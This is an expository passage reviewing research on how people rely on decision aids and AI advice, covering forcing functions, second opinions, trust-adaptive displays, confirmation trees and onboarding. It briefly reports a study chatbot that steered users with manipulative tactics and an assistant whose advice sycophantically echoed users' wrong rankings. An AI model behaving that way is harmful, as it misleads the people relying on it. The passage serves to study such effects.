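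Interventions other than explanations also have a mixed record. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured how well people's reliance matched the correctness of an AI's advice. Across several interventions, including explanations, they counted positive effects in seven studies, negative effects in five and no explicit effect in six.

A designer can test a type of explanation by generating it for a mix of right answers and answers known to be wrong, then showing half of the users the answers with explanations and the other half the answers alone. If users who see explanations reject more of the wrong answers and no more of the right ones, they are using the explanations to check the answers. If they accept more of both, the explanations are only making the aid more persuasive. The designer can later reuse the wrong answers as exercises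 in finding errors.

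## Changing when and how the user decides

An explanation that would expose an aid's error doesn't help users who accept the answer without reading the explanation. Designers can instead change the procedure, for example by making users answer before they see the advice. Such measures, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions, interrupt quick, habitual judgment and push users to think the case through. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where doctors use checklists, take a "time-out" before settling on a diagnosis, or have to rule out an alternative.

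A screener who sees the aid's frame before looking at the bag may see a knife in a shape they would otherwise have taken for a pen. Their impression then partly copies the aid's answer. In theory, if the frame didn't change their impression, the order wouldn't matter, because a screener who uses the best contingent cutoffs would give the same answer whether the frame appeared before or after they looked.

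Having users answer before they see the aid's advice keeps their judgment separate from the aid's and provides the record of unaided accuracy that side-by-side feedback requires. But people who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to give it up. Timing made little difference in the baggage-screening experiments mentioned earlier.

### Forcing people to think about meals

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three forcing designs with 199 online participants. For each photographed meal, participants chose an ingredient to remove, aiming for the one highest in carbohydrates, and another to replace it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. It also suggested replacements, with figures for carbohydrates and flavor.

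In the ordinary designs, the AI's suggestion appeared at once. In one forcing design, participants answered first and could change their answer after seeing the suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message said that the AI was processing the image. In the third, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. This was meant to make them more interested in the suggestion and to avoid the resistance that unwanted advice can provoke.

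The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the table combines them. It shows how well participants chose the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct on meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points but hardly changed overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the averages imply that on the meals it got right, participants were correct about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and about 67% with forcing. This loss nearly canceled out the gain on the meals the AI got wrong.

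If participants had always followed the AI, they would have chosen the right ingredient for 75% of meals, far more than they did with any of the designs. Under-reliance was therefore a bigger problem than over-reliance. With forcing, participants accepted about 12 of the AI's wrong answers per 100 meals and failed to use about 25 of its right ones.

Participants also rated the system as more complex with forcing (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64). They trusted and liked it slightly less, but those differences weren't significant. Across all the designs with AI, people who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Designers who choose the interface users prefer might therefore pick one that leads to more over-reliance.

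Buçinca and her colleagues also report that forcing helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition. On meals the AI got wrong, these people chose both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement 11% of the time with forcing, up from 2% without it. For everyone else, the figure rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change. But both groups improved by similar amounts at choosing the ingredient to remove, so the evidence for a difference comes from the combined measure, on which correct answers were rare.

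### Later experiments

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested cognitive forcing in other tasks, with mixed results. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), participants looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected mistakes in a text. They got a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one, or no explanation. Partial explanations, which leave some of the reasoning to the user, reduced over-reliance.

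*AI Watchdog* (2026) found no benefit from making people think more about a warning. In this preregistered experiment, 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics to steer their choices. Without a warning, participants followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. A warning during the conversation lowered this to 53.7%. But when participants also had to write a reply to the warning, the rate was not detectably lower than with no warning.

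Writing the reply may have distracted people from the chatbot's message, but the experiment didn't measure attention. With only 30 people per group, it could also have missed a modest effect. *AI Watchdog* also cites a 2026 study by Vejandla and colleagues, which found that forcing did not protect people from a biased AI in decisions about mental health emergencies.

A delay can also lead people to decide without the aid. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants worked against a countdown clock to decide whether patients in short case descriptions needed a blood transfusion. They answered before the recommendation appeared in 103 of the 306 decisions for which it was correct and 31 of the 102 for which it was wrong, so they missed good and bad advice at similar rates.

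### Three ways to present a language model's advice

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested three changes to advice from the language model GPT-4o. The 400 participants answered each question alone, saw the advice, and answered again. One group saw the plain advice. Another saw the same advice followed by a fixed disclaimer reminding them to verify the information. A third saw the advice with red and pink highlighting on words the model had been uncertain about when it generated them. The last group got an "implicit answer", which gave the reasoning but left participants to work out the conclusion.

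The table shows results for two difficult questions from the US law school admission test. It covers only cases where the participant's first answer differed from the advice, which was right half the time. The last column uses the earlier formula for how well people tell right advice from wrong.

| Form of advice | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | d′ for advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 34% | 56% | 0.26 |
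| Disclaimer | 29% | 44% | 0.70 |
| Uncertainty highlighting | 48% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Implicit answer | 42% | 37% | 0.53 |

Highlighting and the implicit answer significantly reduced over-reliance. They also seem to have increased under-reliance, but not significantly. Only the disclaimer reduced both errors, though neither error rate changed clearly by itself. It significantly improved the ratio that the researchers used to measure appropriate reliance (p = 0.04).

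The disclaimer's benefit needs to be replicated before designers rely on it. The text was the same for right and wrong advice, so it could help only by prompting people to check the advice. It had no such benefit when participants estimated the number of beans in a jar. Users may also learn to ignore a warning that never changes.

The implicit answer worked badly in the bean task, where participants had to do the last step of the calculation to get the model's suggested number. The share who did not use helpful advice rose from 9% to 33%, while the share who moved towards unhelpful advice fell from 85% to 57%. Relative to the time they had spent on their first answer, participants also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who saw the plain version.

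None of the changes significantly improved final accuracy in either task. On the law school questions, this was partly because participants' first answers were right only 36% of the time. A participant who rejected wrong advice and kept a different wrong answer counted as having avoided over-reliance, but still got the question wrong. Every group answered before seeing the advice, so the experiment can't show whether doing so helps.

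### When slowing people down lowers accuracy

Measures that make people more wary of an aid's wrong answers usually make them more wary of its right ones too. Whether that makes their decisions more accurate depends on how often the aid is wrong. The table applies the rates from the meal experiment to AIs of different accuracy, assuming people would treat right and wrong suggestions as they did in that experiment.

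| AI's accuracy | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs | Always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 46% | 51% | 60% |
| 75% (as tested) | 56% | 57% | 75% |
| 93% | 68% | 64% | 93% |

Forcing improves accuracy if the AI is right on fewer than about 79% of meals and lowers it if the AI is right more often. The exact threshold is uncertain because it depends on a rough estimate of how forcing affected the use of right answers. People would also probably behave differently with an AI that was nearly always right. But it is clear that forcing helps less as the AI becomes more accurate, because there are fewer wrong answers to catch and more right ones that people might reject.

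Observational data on decision time fit this pattern. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), longer decision times were associated with rejecting more advice, both right and wrong. The extra time may not have caused the rejections, because people may take longer when they already doubt the advice.

Slowing down could still help if people use the time to look more closely. If a pause raised the unaided accuracy of the user in the earlier examples from 84% to 89%, their best possible accuracy with the 93.3%-reliable aid would rise from 94.9% to 96.2%.

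Some of the benefit in the meal experiment seems to have come from better judgment. Based on the estimate for right answers, d′ for advice was about 0.2 with the ordinary designs and 0.5 with forcing. Greater wariness alone would not have changed d′. So forcing makes most sense where people can learn something by looking again and the aid isn't much better than they are, or where accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one. If an aid is much better than its users and they already reject too many of its answers, a forced delay is likely to make their decisions worse.

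### Adding a second opinion

A second opinion could be more selective than a pause, because disagreement between two advisers suggests which cases need more thought. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested this in *Does More Advice Help?* with a model that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative and was right on 15 of 20. In the first experiment, 428 people saw the model's answer, and most also saw the answer of another person who had judged the review alone. These peers agreed with the model on about 77%, 50% or 30% of reviews, depending on the group.

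In every group with a second opinion, participants accepted fewer of the model's wrong answers but rejected more of its right ones. Over-reliance fell most when the peers disagreed most often. Accuracy didn't change significantly, but participants took longer and felt more confident when they were right.

The peers who disagreed with the model most were poor advisers. A peer who agreed with the model on only 6 of the 20 reviews disagreed on 14, but the model was wrong on only 5. That peer was therefore wrong on at least 9 reviews and right on at most 11, or 55%. Participants apparently took disagreement as a reason to doubt the model without allowing for how unreliable these peers were.

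A second experiment with 516 people gave similar results whether the researchers described the second opinion as coming from a person or from another AI. In a third experiment, with 336 people, some participants could ask for a second opinion when they wanted one. Among everyone with this option, Lu and colleagues again found less over-reliance and more under-reliance. But participants who asked at least once over-relied less than comparable people without the option and did not reject more right answers. This happened only when the second opinions usually agreed with the model.

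The result suggests that people can sometimes tell when they need more advice, as in Liang and colleagues' experiments, where they asked for help mainly with the harder dot images. However, people who ask for second opinions may already be more careful, and comparing them with similar people may not remove that difference. Advice on request also can't help users who are wrong but sure they are right.

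### Displays that respond to trust

Forcing and second opinions make users more doubtful even if they already doubt the aid too much. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried to make users more or less doubtful as needed. Participants answered 30 questions. For each one, they gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The display for the next question depended on that rating.

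If a participant's trust was below 5, the AI's answer came with a short argument in its favor. If trust was above 8, the answer came with reasons why it might be wrong. One group of participants answered science questions and was right 67% of the time without the AI. A second group, of doctors, chose the right diagnosis 74% of the time. The simulated AI was right on 71% of questions, or on 64% in a version that overstated its confidence.

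The kind of mistake doctors made varied with their trust in the AI. When trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% when trust was higher.

Across the tasks, showing supporting arguments when trust was low reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31% and improved accuracy by 10% to 19%. Showing counterarguments when trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%. These figures cover only questions where the participant's first answer differed from the AI's, so the improvement over all questions was smaller. Showing the same arguments all the time helped less and sometimes made decisions worse.

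The researchers then tried delays without arguments. When trust was high, making participants wait 10 seconds after seeing the AI's answer reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy. When trust was low, showing "AI is thinking" for 10 seconds before the answer appeared did not help. So a pause seems to reduce over-reliance but not under-reliance, which fits the objection to slowing people down.

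In a final experiment, a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, gave the advice and the arguments on science questions.

| | Same display throughout | Display adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct decisions when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The gains are large, but they come from groups of only 20 or 30 people. Participants who saw a supporting argument also had to wait 15 seconds before giving their final answer, so the wait could explain some of the effect. The display may also have changed participants' trust, and therefore which questions counted as low or high trust.

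An ordinary aid would have no measure of how much its user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of right and wrong answers, but their best method's estimates correlated only moderately with users' own ratings (about 0.51) and often missed moments of very low or high trust. Asking users to rate their trust after every case would be tiresome in a job with hundreds of cases a day, and users often wouldn't know yet whether the aid had been right.

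High trust can be appropriate. In these experiments, the AI was about as accurate as the participants, so accepting or rejecting nearly all of its advice was a poor policy. But if an aid is right 93% of the time and its user 84%, a trust rating of 9 may be justified, and giving the user reasons to doubt the aid could do harm. A better rule would compare the user's trust with the aid's measured accuracy, which Srinivasan and Thomason suggest for future work.

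### Letting a second person settle disagreements

These interfaces still leave users to weigh the aid's answer against their own judgment, which they do badly. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) replaces this step with a fixed rule. A person and an AI each judge the case independently. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person decides.

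Suppose that each person is right on 80% of cases, the AI is right on 85%, and all errors are independent. In 100 cases, the first person and the AI will both be right on 68 and both wrong on 3. They disagree on the other 29, and the second person gets 80% of these right, or 23.2. The total is 91.2 correct decisions. In general, with *h* for each person's accuracy and *m* for the AI's,

accuracy = *hm* + *h*²(1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*)*mh*.

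The tree is more accurate than one person (80%), the AI alone (85%), or a majority vote of three people (89.6%). It uses an average of 1.29 human judgments per case, while the majority vote uses 2.32 if the third person votes only when the first two disagree. One person using the best contingent cutoffs with this AI would get about 89% right, so the tree's 29 extra judgments per 100 cases add about two correct decisions.

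The rule amounts to accepting the AI's answer unless two people independently reject it. If two people are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 94% of the time, so it makes sense to let them overrule any AI that is right less often.

People often make the same mistakes, though. Suppose the second person gives the same answer as the first in 60% of cases, whether or not it is right, and judges independently in the rest. The second person is still right 80% of the time, but often repeats the first person's errors. The tree's accuracy falls to 84.5%, slightly below the AI's.

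Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing sets of human and AI judgments about skin cancer, deepfake videos, world events and whether defendants would be arrested again. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments, but it was less accurate than the AI alone on all six sets. The people's answers were more alike than their accuracy would explain, and in five sets they were more like each other's than like the AI's.

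An organization that cared only about accuracy would therefore have done best to let the AI decide in all six cases. The tree is more useful where the law or public trust requires a human to approve each decision, or where several people already judge each case. European guidelines, for example, recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram. The results come from combining answers that people had already given, so they don't show how a second reader would behave knowing that every case was disputed.

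When misses are worse than false alarms, or the reverse, a designer can also adjust the tree by moving the AI's cutoff. At one extreme, the AI always outputs "signal," and the final answer is "signal" if either person says so. At the other, the AI never outputs "signal," and both people must say it. Cutoffs in between give a range of compromises between misses and false alarms.

### An aid that combines the evidence

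Software can also combine some of the information before the user decides. McCarley, Knight and Fletcher (2024), in *Decision support improves information integration and criterion placement*, studied a task like identifying contacts on a military display. Participants had to combine several readings for each contact and account for how common each kind of contact was (its base rate). In some conditions the readings changed over time. Some participants had an aid that combined the readings and base rates optimally.

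The calculation is easy for software but hard to do by eye. Suppose that only one contact in four is hostile, so the odds are 1 to 3 before any readings. Two readings favor "hostile" by 2 to 1 and 3 to 1, and another favors "not hostile" by 4 to 1. The odds of a hostile contact are then 1/3 × 2 × 3 / 4 = 0.5, or a probability of one third, so "not hostile" is the better answer even though most of the readings favor "hostile".

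The aid moved participants' cutoffs closer to the best position and helped them combine readings that changed over time. McCarley and colleagues suggest that such aids may be especially useful when one answer is much more common than the other or when evidence arrives gradually. People working alone adjust too little for base rates, and an aid that includes base rates corrects this.

An aid that only combines readings the operator can also see calls for a different policy from one that has its own evidence. If it combines the readings perfectly and the operator sees nothing else, the operator has nothing to add and should always agree. The operator would have reason to overrule the aid after receiving a radio message that never reached it, but not because of a feeling that the readings look hostile.

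## Training people in a better agreement strategy

Operators who know that an aid has already combined all the readings may still overrule it because a contact looks hostile. A better display won't necessarily stop them, so trainers try to change the rule people use to decide when to agree with the aid. They can explain a better rule, have people practice it, let them see the aid fail, or teach them which cases it tends to get wrong.

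### Teaching the rule

Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, trace poor choices about automation to three causes. People may not realize they have a choice, they may misjudge which option is better (an appraisal error), or they may knowingly choose the worse one (an intent error).

In 2007, the same three researchers used feedback to address appraisal errors and scenario training to address intent errors. In scenario training, people practice choosing between the machine and their own judgment in described situations.

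A made-up example shows why a trainer might need both feedback and scenario training. Suppose 100 people refuse to use an aid that is better than they are. Fifty underestimate it and would use it if they knew it was better. Thirty know it is better and refuse anyway. The other 20 underestimate it and would refuse even if they knew it was better. If each remedy always worked, feedback alone would get 50 people to use the aid and scenario training alone would get 30, but the two together would get all 100. A trial of either remedy alone would therefore underestimate how many more people would use the aid if that remedy were added to the other.

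People may knowingly choose the worse option because they don't want a machine to beat them. Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*, call this the John Henry effect, after the folk hero who raced a steam drill. They predicted that the more people had invested in their own unaided performance, the less willing they would be to use automation. Some of Liang and colleagues' participants said they wanted to compete against the algorithm. Showing such people their score next to the machine's might encourage the rivalry, so a trainer could try giving the person and machine a joint score.

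*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) makes a similar distinction for people working with AI. Feedback can fail to change what people say they believe about the AI, change it too little, or change it without affecting how much they rely on the AI. If beliefs don't change, the designer might try cumulative summaries or prompts to reflect on the evidence. If beliefs change but reliance doesn't, people may need help turning those beliefs into a decision.

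Some people have the right beliefs but have never thought of the better strategy. In *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (Koehler and James, 2009), 120 students learned that 30 of 40 marbles drawn from a bag had been green, then guessed the colors of 20 more draws for 50 cents per correct guess. Of the students included in the final analysis, 46 strictly matched their guesses to the share of green marbles they believed to be in the bag, and only 14 guessed green every time. When the researchers later described both strategies, 18 of the 46 matchers (39%) ranked always guessing green as the more profitable one. In a second study, 15 of 46 matchers did (33%).

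In their 2010 experiment with coins under colored cups, Koehler and James asked some participants to compare the two strategies before they started guessing. These participants were more likely to maximise and less likely to match than those who went straight to the task. They got no practice or feedback, so being shown the better strategy was enough to change what some people did.

Still, describing the strategies isn't enough for everyone. In the first marble study, 52 students ranked matching above maximising and 50 ranked them the other way round. A trainer could add the expected earnings, which are $7.50 for maximising (guessing green all 20 times) and $6.25 for matching.

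These tasks resemble the situation of someone who has only the aid's answer. People who also have their own evidence need a rule for when to overrule the aid. If half of all cases contain a signal and the person's errors are unrelated to the aid's, the best contingent cutoffs amount to an instruction simple enough to teach. With a 93% reliable aid, people should keep their own answer when they are more than 93% sure of it, and otherwise give the aid's. The person with a d′ of 2 in the earlier examples would be that sure on about 38% of cases. By following the instruction, they would be right on 94.9% of all cases, the same as with the best cutoffs.

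People can follow this instruction only if their sense of certainty is accurate. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) tested a tutorial meant to correct people's views of their own competence. Overall, the tutorial didn't significantly change how appropriately people relied on an AI system or how accurate they were. People who had overestimated themselves relied on the AI more appropriately afterwards, but those who had underestimated themselves did worse. A trainer should therefore find out whether trainees overestimate or underestimate themselves before trying to correct them, because people who already defer too much shouldn't be taught to doubt themselves more.

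### Practicing the better policy

Someone who always decides quickly gets feedback only on quick decisions, so they never find out how much more accurate they would be if they waited. Suppose each observation of a ship gives a d′ of 0.5, and the observations are independent. Someone who decides after 5 observations will be right 71% of the time, and someone who decides after 20 will be right 87% of the time.

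In *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025) made people try the better policy first. Participants studied ship movements with help from a machine learning aid. At first, they had to collect a lot of evidence and use the aid. Afterwards, they could decide how much evidence to collect and when to use the aid.

Given the choice, participants collected less evidence and used the aid less often than during training, but they performed better than on trials without the aid. Patton and colleagues suggest that a short period of required practice could suit jobs where operators want to keep control over their decisions.

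The comparison with unaided trials can't show how much of the improvement came from the required practice. Participants had an aid available in the later trials, and even people who use an aid poorly often do better with it than without it. To isolate the effect of the training, researchers would have to compare these participants with others who had the same amount of practice but could use the aid as they liked from the start.

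Participants may have had good reasons to go back to making fewer observations. Collecting evidence takes time, and each further observation improves accuracy less than the one before. In the example, going from 20 observations to 35 raises accuracy only from 87% to 93%. Participants who stopped at 20 after having to make 35 might have been sensibly saving effort, or they might have been giving up accuracy that the job required.

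### Experiencing the aid's failures

Telling people that an aid can fail has less effect than letting them see it fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), 24 engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When a fault occurred, an aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each visible for ten seconds.

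All the students were told that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, it worked perfectly for half of them but failed to report two of the ten faults for the other half, and the experimenter made sure those students knew about the failures. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| | Had seen the aid miss faults | Had only been warned |
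|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while the aid was silent | 19 | 14 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 18% | 22% |

After the first miss in the test, the students who had only heard the warning were nearly as good at catching the second as those who had seen failures in training. They seem to have learned about as much from that one miss as the others had from two in training, though in a real spacecraft they might have learned it too late.

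The lesson didn't carry over to the aid's diagnoses. Both groups looked at about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, and 74% of all students accepted the wrong one, with almost no difference between the groups. By contrast, in a 2006 experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, participants who had seen false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't check more while the aid was silent.

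People who learn to doubt an aid's all-clears therefore don't necessarily learn to doubt its alarms. This is useful if only one is unreliable, because they can keep trusting the other. If both can be wrong, trainees need to see both misses and false alarms.

Seeing an aid fail once can make people less likely to accept its errors for some time afterwards. In *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), 88 engineering students did a similar task. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis in the experimental session was wrong. The aid then gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. Of the 44 students who had seen the early failure, 2 accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who hadn't.

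Among students who worked with the aid for two hours, those who had seen it fail early looked at 97% of the readings needed to verify its correct diagnoses, compared with 92% for the others. This difference lasted throughout the session, and the students who had seen the failure didn't take significantly longer. Their trust in the aid fell sharply after the failure and recovered slowly, but never reached the other group's level.

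More checking doesn't always lead people to the right answer. Five of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading that could have exposed it. Four of the five seem not to have properly taken in what they saw, which Reichenbach and colleagues compare to looking without seeing. Training that rewards people for clicking on the right readings could make this worse, because they can earn the reward without thinking about the readings.

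People also have to be able to see an aid's failures to learn from them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who learned the correct answers adjusted their reliance to how reliable the assistant was. Participants in a second experiment, who weren't shown the correct answers, didn't adjust in the same way. Their later judgments of the assistant suggested that they had noticed something wrong, but they hadn't acted on it.

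Trainers usually have to plant errors by the aid in the practice cases, because trainees may not see any by chance. If the aid is right 93% of the time, about a quarter of trainees would see no errors in 20 cases. If it is right 99% of the time, more than four fifths would see none. But planting errors makes the aid look less accurate than it is. If 5 of 20 practice answers are wrong, trainees may conclude that the aid is right 75% of the time.

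### When exposure teaches too much doubt

In the spacecraft experiments, doubting the aid could help a careful student, because the readings showed whether the aid was right. In many other tasks, people have no way to check for certain, so they can act on their doubt only by rejecting more answers, including right ones.

*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested such a task with 234 people. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from an AI, which highlighted the words that had influenced it. The advice was right on eight of every ten reviews in the main task.

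Between two sets of ten reviews, most participants did an exercise the researchers called debugging. They looked at eight more reviews, corrected the highlighting where they thought it was misleading, and said whether the advice was right. After each review, they learned the answer and saw which highlights they had missed. The advice was wrong on four of the eight reviews, compared with one in five in the main task.

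| | Before debugging | After debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | 38% | 30% |
| Kept a right first answer when the advice was wrong | 64% | 61% |

After the exercise, participants were less willing to take good advice and no better at resisting bad advice. They had been relying on the AI too little even before the exercise, since always following it would have made them right on 80% of reviews. On average, they thought it was right on only about 60%, so a lesson about its mistakes was the wrong training for most of them.

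The exercise may not have caused all of this decline. Another 57 participants judged the same eight extra reviews without debugging or feedback, and He and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how their reliance changed. Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy fell only slightly, from about 6.0 to 5.9 out of 10. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that debugging helped and only weak evidence that it did harm.

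A trainer could avoid giving a false impression of how often the aid fails by teaching what errors look like separately from how often they happen. Trainees could first study a set of errors, after being told that the examples were selected, and then practice on cases where the aid fails at its normal rate. They should also see cases in which people wrongly overruled a correct answer, since otherwise they would learn only about the mistake of accepting a wrong one.

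Seeing an aid fail during training may not change how people combine its answer with their own evidence. Kneeland and Houpt (2021), in *Do people use all information when making decisions with an automated aid?*, had people judge lengths quickly with a reliable but imperfect aid. They tested whether performance incentives or early failures during training encouraged people to use both the aid and their own evidence. In every condition, response times suggested that people consulted one source at a time and stopped as soon as one gave them an answer.

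However, people's answers suggested that they used the aid on some trials and their own view on others. This resembles the mixed strategy that Tikhomirov and colleagues found, in which people sometimes defer to the aid without weighing their own evidence. Kneeland and Houpt point out that switching between sources may be useful when decisions have to be fast. A trainer who wants people to weigh both sources may need to give them a reason to do so and more time to decide.

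### Teaching people where the aid errs

Knowing which of an AI's answers to doubt is more useful than doubting them in general. In this field, onboarding means training people to know when to rely on an AI system before they start using it. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) based its method on a simple model of how people learn this. In this model, people begin with a general tendency to rely on the AI or not, but when a new case resembles one from training, they do what worked in the training case. The trainer can therefore choose examples that correct as many bad tendencies as possible.

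In that early version, participants had to work out and describe the patterns themselves, and only half got them right. Those who did performed significantly better afterwards, though they may have been better at the task to begin with. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) therefore had software find and describe the patterns.

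The software first compares records of people working alone and with the AI. It places similar cases close together on a kind of map and looks for regions where people would make fewer errors if they relied on the AI more, or less, than they usually do. A language model then describes each region. The software also gives the model similar cases from outside the region so that it can make the description more specific. For a set of pictures that all contained apples, this changed the description from "fruit" to "apple".

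Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model. Some participants also saw on-screen recommendations about when to use the AI's answer.

| | Traffic lights: correct | Exam questions: correct |
|---|---|---|
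| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no onboarding | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI after onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Recommendations without onboarding | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Onboarding and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Onboarding significantly improved accuracy with the photographs (p = 0.04), and made the person and the AI together more accurate than either alone. If their errors were unrelated and half of the photographs contained a traffic light, the best contingent cutoffs with yes-or-no answers would give about 85% accuracy. People's accuracy with onboarding would then be more than halfway from the AI's accuracy to that figure. People with onboarding also decided faster, in 5.9 seconds per photograph instead of 7.8.

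Another group, whose onboarding used regions found by an older method, got 80.4% right, which wasn't significantly better than no onboarding. The researchers take this as a sign that their own regions made the difference. But the two onboarding groups differed by only 2.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so the experiment can't show that one set of regions taught people more than the other.

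All participants, with or without onboarding, saw a card listing the AI's accuracy on various kinds of photograph. Users can recognize some of these kinds, such as photographs without cars, on which the AI was right 83% of the time. The card also listed the AI's accuracy by number of traffic lights, which was 90% for photographs with more than five and 62% for those with one to four. A person who can't tell whether there is a traffic light can't use those two figures to decide whether to trust the AI. Descriptions for onboarding have to rely on features that people can see before they know the answer.

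### Why onboarding failed on the exam questions

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for the reason why onboarding hadn't helped with the exam questions. They first checked whether the language model's errors formed patterns worth teaching. For each group of similar questions, they calculated

coverage = errors in the group / all of the model's errors

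error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group.

High coverage means the lesson addresses many of the model's errors, and a high error ratio means it won't lead people to reject too many correct answers. The researchers considered a group worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model was wrong at least one time in three. They found such groups, so a lack of patterns wasn't the problem.

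The pattern-finding software was a more likely cause. Stringham and colleagues had another model rate how well each method's descriptions matched the known patterns, on a scale from 1 to 5. Mozannar and colleagues' method scored at most 3.25. Descriptions with a score of 3 often left out something important, so participants may have learned vague or misleading rules. Simply showing a language model all the errors and asking what they had in common scored closer to 4 in several cases.

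The researchers also measured success differently. Twenty people said whether they would use the AI for each of 20 exam questions, learned its strengths and weaknesses from descriptions, and then went through the same questions again. Eighteen got better at anticipating when it would fail. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios, apparently because people applied some of the descriptions to questions they didn't fit.

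The experiment had no untrained group, so part of the overall improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice. Most participants were doctoral students in language technology or their friends, who may have been unusually willing to study the descriptions. Participants without graduate training in computer science improved more.

People can learn where a model errs without making better decisions, because they may be even worse at those questions themselves. Someone who is right on a share *h* of the questions in a group should answer them alone only if

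error ratio > (1 − *h*) / *h*.

If people must either use the model's answer or ignore it, someone who is right on 84% of the questions should ignore the model once the error ratio exceeds 0.19. Someone who is right on 53%, about the average for the exam questions, should ignore it only above 0.89. At the researchers' threshold of 0.5, the model is still right two times in three, so the average participant would lose accuracy by avoiding it. A lesson should teach this person to look for another source if one is available, and otherwise to use the model without being confident in its answer.

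### AI literacy courses

AI literacy courses teach people about AI systems in general instead of one system's errors. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task, but it also cites a 2025 preprint in which a short lesson didn't reduce students' over-reliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations.

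In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, with help from an AI assistant, before and after an AI literacy lesson. The lesson had no significant effect on the accuracy of their final rankings.

The assistant's advice partly repeated what people had told it. Their first rankings included about two wrong items on average, and each additional wrong item predicted about 0.25 more in the assistant's recommendations. General scepticism is a poor defense against this, because the advice looks like independent confirmation. Training could more specifically teach people to ask the assistant for its ranking before revealing their own.

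Bad advice can also mislead people with professional training. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o's suggestions. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received some with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. The group with flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

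The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output, according to the trial's registration, Akhtar (2025), *Trust or Verify?*. Participants had therefore been trained in the skill they needed to catch the errors. But they all took the course, so the trial can't show whether physicians without it would have done just as badly or far worse. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, another trial in Pakistan, also recruited only physicians with AI training.

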